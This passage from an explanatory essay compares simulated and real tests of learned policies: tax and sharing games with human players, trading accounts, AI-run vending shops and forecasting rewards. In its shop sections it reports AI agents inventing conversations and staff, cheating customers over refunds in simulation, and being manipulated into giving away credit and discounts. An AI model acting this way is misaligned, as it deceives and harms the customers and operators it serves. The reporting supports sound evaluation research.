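Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, US federal rates, Saez rates and a learned schedule. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their coins and fell with their labor. On average, they earned a total of $11.26 for about half an hour.

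The game differed from the simulation in several ways. It had no trading, because none of the trading screens the researchers tried was usable enough. Only building counted as labor, and the screen showed participants how many more houses were worth building. People also earned much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. Finally, the government no longer adapted its taxes but used one fixed schedule the researchers had picked from training, which had higher rates on middle incomes than the alternatives.

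In the first batch (58 people, 51 episodes), the learned tax schedule scored about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, and its advantage was statistically significant only over having no taxes. In the second batch (51 people, 60 episodes), it was significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure, welfare weighted toward participants with fewer coins.

The 16% advantage over Saez did not appear with people, but they were tested with a fixed schedule, and the 16% came from a government that changed its rates every period. In simulation, the fixed schedule was also only competitive with the Saez rates, so the human results roughly agree with the simulation.

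The evidence is thin, though. The second batch started with 68 episodes, enough for 17 groups to play under all four systems. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 episodes in the two batches because the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, usually a sign of a bad connection or an absent player. Productivity is half of the first batch's score, so if one tax system made people give up, dropping those episodes would have hidden some of the lost productivity.

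People also did things the simulated workers had never learned, such as blocking others from the wood and stone or trapping them in corners, but the learned schedule still performed well. A simulator can rank policies correctly even when it models behavior wrongly, though it may not do so for the next policy. The drinks shop's simulator ranked policies correctly with sales figures that were a quarter too low.

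### Simulated players fitted to human data

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, wanted a rule for sharing money that a majority would vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they used simulated players that imitate people, unlike the workers in the AI Economist, which maximize their reward.

In each of ten rounds, four players choose how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it out. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The researchers began with three familiar rules:

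- Equal shares. Each coin a player puts in returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so keeping it pays better, and contributions shrink over time.
- Payment in proportion to coins contributed. Everyone gains by contributing, but the rich player stays far ahead.
- Payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contribute. If players with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins contribute everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins and each gets 6.4. The rich player loses 3.6 coins, and in the experiment rich players tended to stop contributing when the others had so little.

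The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like earlier participants, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the networks' votes. They then tried the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule mostly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half.

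To test the learned rule, researchers had new groups play one game under it and one under a rival rule, then vote on which game to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Participants | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2,508 across the first three tests | 66% |
| By coins contributed | | 61% |
| By fraction contributed | | 55% |
| Learned from reward-maximizing players | 736 | 57% |
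| Decisions of trained human referees | 244 | 63% |

The fourth rival matters most for simulated economies. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way, except that its simulated players maximized their own winnings instead of imitating people. This version paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the players the rule was meant to favor. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two learned rules did equally well. Both simulators used the same game, so the difference in votes came from how the simulated players behaved.

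In the most unequal games, where the other players had only 2 or 4 coins each, voters showed no reliable preference between the learned rule, which got 47% of the votes, and payment by fraction contributed. A rule can also win a majority vote without serving a minority's interests, and in this game the rich player is always outnumbered.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Can Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour in a Common-Pool Resource Problem* (2025), a later study from the same group, Koster and others had a trained manager hand out resources from a shared pool to players, who could keep them or return them with interest. If players kept too much, the pool ran dry. The team again fitted neural networks to human play first, then trained the manager to maximize the players' total return. With new human players, the manager produced a larger and more equal surplus than the other rules tested.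 It gave out more when the pool was full and temporarily cut off players who returned little. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the manager, and players liked it better.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the circular problem that made both studies collect human data more than once. Training a good rule requires a model of how people respond to it, but the data for that model can only come from people who have played under the rule. One team started from a random sharing rule and alternated between collecting votes and retraining. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules written by people. The method works because a new group of players costs little, whereas a government would need a new tax system for each round.

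### Trading policies on days they have not seen

A trading policy can fail on new data even when the simulator's rules stay the same. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied policies that try to sell a large block of shares within 30 minutes at the lowest cost. They trained the policies on records of 100 Chinese stocks from April to June 2022 and tested them on records from August. They measured cost as how far the policy's selling price fell below the average market price, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a negative cost means the policy sold above the average.

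| Policy | Training months | August |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sales at regular intervals | – | 14.1 |
| A method published in 2021 | −4.9 | 11.9 |
| The researchers' tuned PPO | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| The same PPO with predicted market statistics | −4.7 | −4.6 |

The 2021 method's gap of 16.8 basis points amounts to €1,680 on a sale worth €1 million. Zhang and colleagues showed the cause of the gap in a toy market with random prices. With little data, a policy memorized when the price had peaked in each recorded sequence and sold nearly everything at that moment. It earned 4.03 in training and 1.41 on new sequences. With a hundred times as much data, it earned 1.86 in training and 1.83 on new sequences.

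Running more episodes doesn't help, since they all replay the same three months. The remedy in the last row of the table was to give the policy forecasts of a few quantities, such as price trend and volatility, which are easier to predict than the exact minute of a peak. The August test still ran in a simulator that replays recorded prices with only a temporary reaction to the policy's orders, so it measures memorization and leaves market impact mostly untested.

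### Live trading accounts

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL*, traded Chinese shares with their own money for 402 trading days, from July 2024 to February 2026, using software that language models wrote and revised under their supervision. The first strategy had looked excellent in a simulation that ignored trading costs. In that simulation, it traded at a rate of 67 times the portfolio's value a year. Each real purchase or sale cost about 0.08% of the amount traded, so trading at that rate would cost about 5% of the portfolio a year if the figure of 67 counts purchases and sales together, or about 11% if it counts only one side.

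The table gives annualized returns after costs, next to the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

| Period | Trading days | Account | CSI 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily trading | 73 | 11.0% | 48.2% |
| Weekly trading, with experiments | 235 | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| Weekly trading, revised system | 94 | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| Whole study | 402 | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The account gained 30% over the whole study. A simple mix of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold gained 40% over the same period, although Liu and Chen did not match its risk to the account's.

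The last 94 days look impressive, but they contain little evidence. A common measure of trading skill, the information ratio, divides the average annual return above the index by the yearly volatility of that difference. If the daily differences are independent, the strength of the evidence is roughly

$$t\approx \text{IR}\times\sqrt{\text{years}}$$

and researchers usually want *t* to be at least 2. The account's information ratio in those days was 2.66, far above what most professional investors achieve, but 94 days are only about 0.38 years, so *t* is about 1.6. Liu and Chen's own regression gives 1.69 and a *p*-value of 0.094, and they call the result inconclusive. A trader with a still respectable ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach a *t* of 2. The number of decisions is smaller than the number of days, too, because an account that trades once a week makes about 19 rounds of decisions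 in 94 days.

Shorter contests provide even less evidence of skill. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Two gained 22% and 5%, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%, while bitcoin ended close to where it had started. If six traders have no skill, the luckiest is expected to finish 1.27 standard deviations above their average. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 days with live prices and found that models ranked higher as chatbots did not necessarily trade better.

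These contests used ordinary language models, so they can't show whether training in a market simulator helps. A direct test would compare a model trained in a simulator with the same model without that training. Both would trade on the same days, so much of the market noise would cancel in the comparison.

### Real shops

Andon Labs has come closest to a matched comparison, running both a simulated vending business and several real ones. In the original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, the better models made a profit in most runs. All models also had runs that failed because they misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got sidetracked by irrelevant matters.

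In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model could search the web, set prices and talk to customers over the office chat. The shop lost money. Claude turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a drink that cost $15 online. It bought metal cubes and sold them below cost, and it charged $3 for a cola next to a fridge where the same cola was free. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When a customer pointed out that 99% of the shop's customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, Claude announced an end to the codes but brought them back within days.

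One of these problems, the loss of coherence over long runs, had already appeared in the simulator. In the office, Claude invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee and later promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Discounts were among the shop's most persistent problems, but the original simulator calculated sales with a formula, so no simulated customer could ask for one. A model trained on that simulator would have had no chance to learn to refuse them.

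Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven real machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and technology companies. The machines had sold goods worth more than $14,000 to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 after a customer falsely corrected its arithmetic. Another agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 to someone who had copied an Andon Labs employee's chat profile, but a human check stopped the order. These customers were unusual because many worked in AI and tried daily to trick the agents. Agents in a street shop would face fewer such attempts and might do better.

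The second phase of the office shop, reported in December 2025, used newer models, a customer database and a second AI as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers. Staff could still interest the agents in bad ideas, including a contract on the future price of onions, which US law forbids.

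*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of Andon Labs' founders, gives results for two later and harder businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Between early March and late June 2026, the store took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on running the models, not counting rent, staff or stock. The café lost about $6,000 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ordered too much and told a customer how to claim an invented 99% discount. The café did somewhat better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini had run it during the publicity of its opening, so the model wasn't the only difference.

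GPT-5.5 also repeated a mistake seen in the drinks shop. Asked to justify the café's opening hours, it found no recorded sales outside them and concluded that the hours were right. The café had never been open at other times, so its records couldn't show what it would sell then.

| Problem | In the simulation | In real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track over long runs | Shown by the first version | Invented meetings and staff |
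| Giving away goods and discounts | Impossible in the first version | Frequent |
| Impersonation of staff | Not reported | Nearly sold MacBooks for $5 |
| Withholding refunds to save money | Shown by the second version | Not a main problem in the 2025 reports |

In the simulation, models have cheated customers to save a few dollars, while in real shops they were mostly too generous. The simulation and the shops used different models, so the simulation itself may not have caused the harsher behavior. Still, the comparison suggests that training an agent only against the misconduct seen in the simulation would not prepare it to avoid being too generous in a real shop.

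Andon Labs has used its real shops to improve its simulations. After seeing how messy real vending was, the company added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to the second version of Vending-Bench. Petersson describes a more direct method called forking, in which the company copies a running business at a chosen moment, with all the agent's past messages and records, and continues it in simulation. After a real radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request, the company replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

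Forking a real incident into many simulated runs lets researchers measure how often it happens. Petersson reports that models suspected a simulation much less with this method, especially in the first few turns. After the copy is made, however, simulated customers replace the real ones. A training episode can therefore start from a realistic situation, but the reward for a new price still depends on how the simulation models demand.

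### Real outcomes as the reward

Some researchers train models on real events instead of simulated customers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and coauthors gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions from a prediction market together with news headlines, and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and in a simulated test its bets would have returned over 10%.

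A standard reward for such training is the negative of the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score favors honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.25.

Forecasting has a technical advantage over running a shop because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event. A program can therefore draw many forecasts for one question and score them all against the same outcome. GRPO requires this kind of comparison, which a real shop can't provide.

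There is a serious risk that a model will already have the answer to a forecasting question, either because its original training data covered the event or because a search tool returns an article from after it. Chandak and coauthors (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generate questions automatically from daily news, which supplies far more of them than prediction markets do. They let the model search only a stored archive of earlier articles. Even so, each new base model is trained on more recent news, which makes some of the old questions useless.

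Trading losses are harder to use. Despite its name, OOM-RL (out-of-money reinforcement learning) did not change any language model's weights. When the account lost money, a person diagnosed the cause and wrote instructions for the language model, which revised the trading software. The researchers switched from daily to weekly trading by hand, as a result of a discussion with a model. That was a sensible use of the losses, because a person can see that trading costs are the problem long before the daily returns contain enough information to train on.

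| | Simulator | Resolved questions | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds to hours | Weeks or months, or none for past events | Days to years |
| Noise | More runs reduce it | One outcome per question | One market history |
| Volume | Limited by computing | Thousands of questions, many about the same events | A few decisions a week |
| Leaked answers | Agent may learn the hidden formula | Old news and search results | None for future prices |
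| Untried actions | Scored, but perhaps wrongly | Not scored | Not scored |

The last row shows a limit on how far forecasting can replace a simulator. A model can learn to predict whether the European Central Bank will cut interest rates without learning whether it should. Conditional questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% if the bank cuts, don't solve this problem because they resolve only if the bank cuts. The bank usually cuts when it already expects low inflation, so the answers mix the effect of the cut with the reasons for it.

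### From a ten-round game to a country

In the tax and sharing experiments, people played games that the researchers had programmed. The simulators could therefore copy the rules for production and payment, exactly in the sharing game and with a few changes in the tax game. Only the players' behavior was uncertain, and Koster and colleagues could model that behavior using data from earlier games. The main tests of their sharing rule involved more than 600 groups of four, each a separate small economy. Episodes took minutes, and a bad rule cost a participant a few dollars.

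A country has only one economy, nobody knows its rules of production exactly, and its people can respond to a tax in many more ways than simulated workers can. The AI Economist's workers can shift income between periods, but they can't hide it, move abroad, retire early or choose a different education for their children. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the AI Economist's ranking of tax systems holds only if people take no actions outside the model. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behavior will shape a policy may try to influence it. For example, participants in a tax trial could work less during it to get lower rates afterwards.

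They also point out that the AI Economist's tax rates were above 50% at every income level and reached about 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues never proposed using these taxes. They write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on the AI Economist, also declines to endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking.

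Trying a learned tax schedule on a whole country would also yield very little information per year. Suppose the schedule raises annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, and growth varies by 2 points from year to year for other reasons. By the same calculation as for the trading account, it would take 400 years to reach a *t* of 2. A trial with randomly chosen households could measure within a few years how they change their working hours. Like the study of the 2001 tax rebates, it would miss the economy-wide effects, so a government would again have to rely on a simulator to estimate them.
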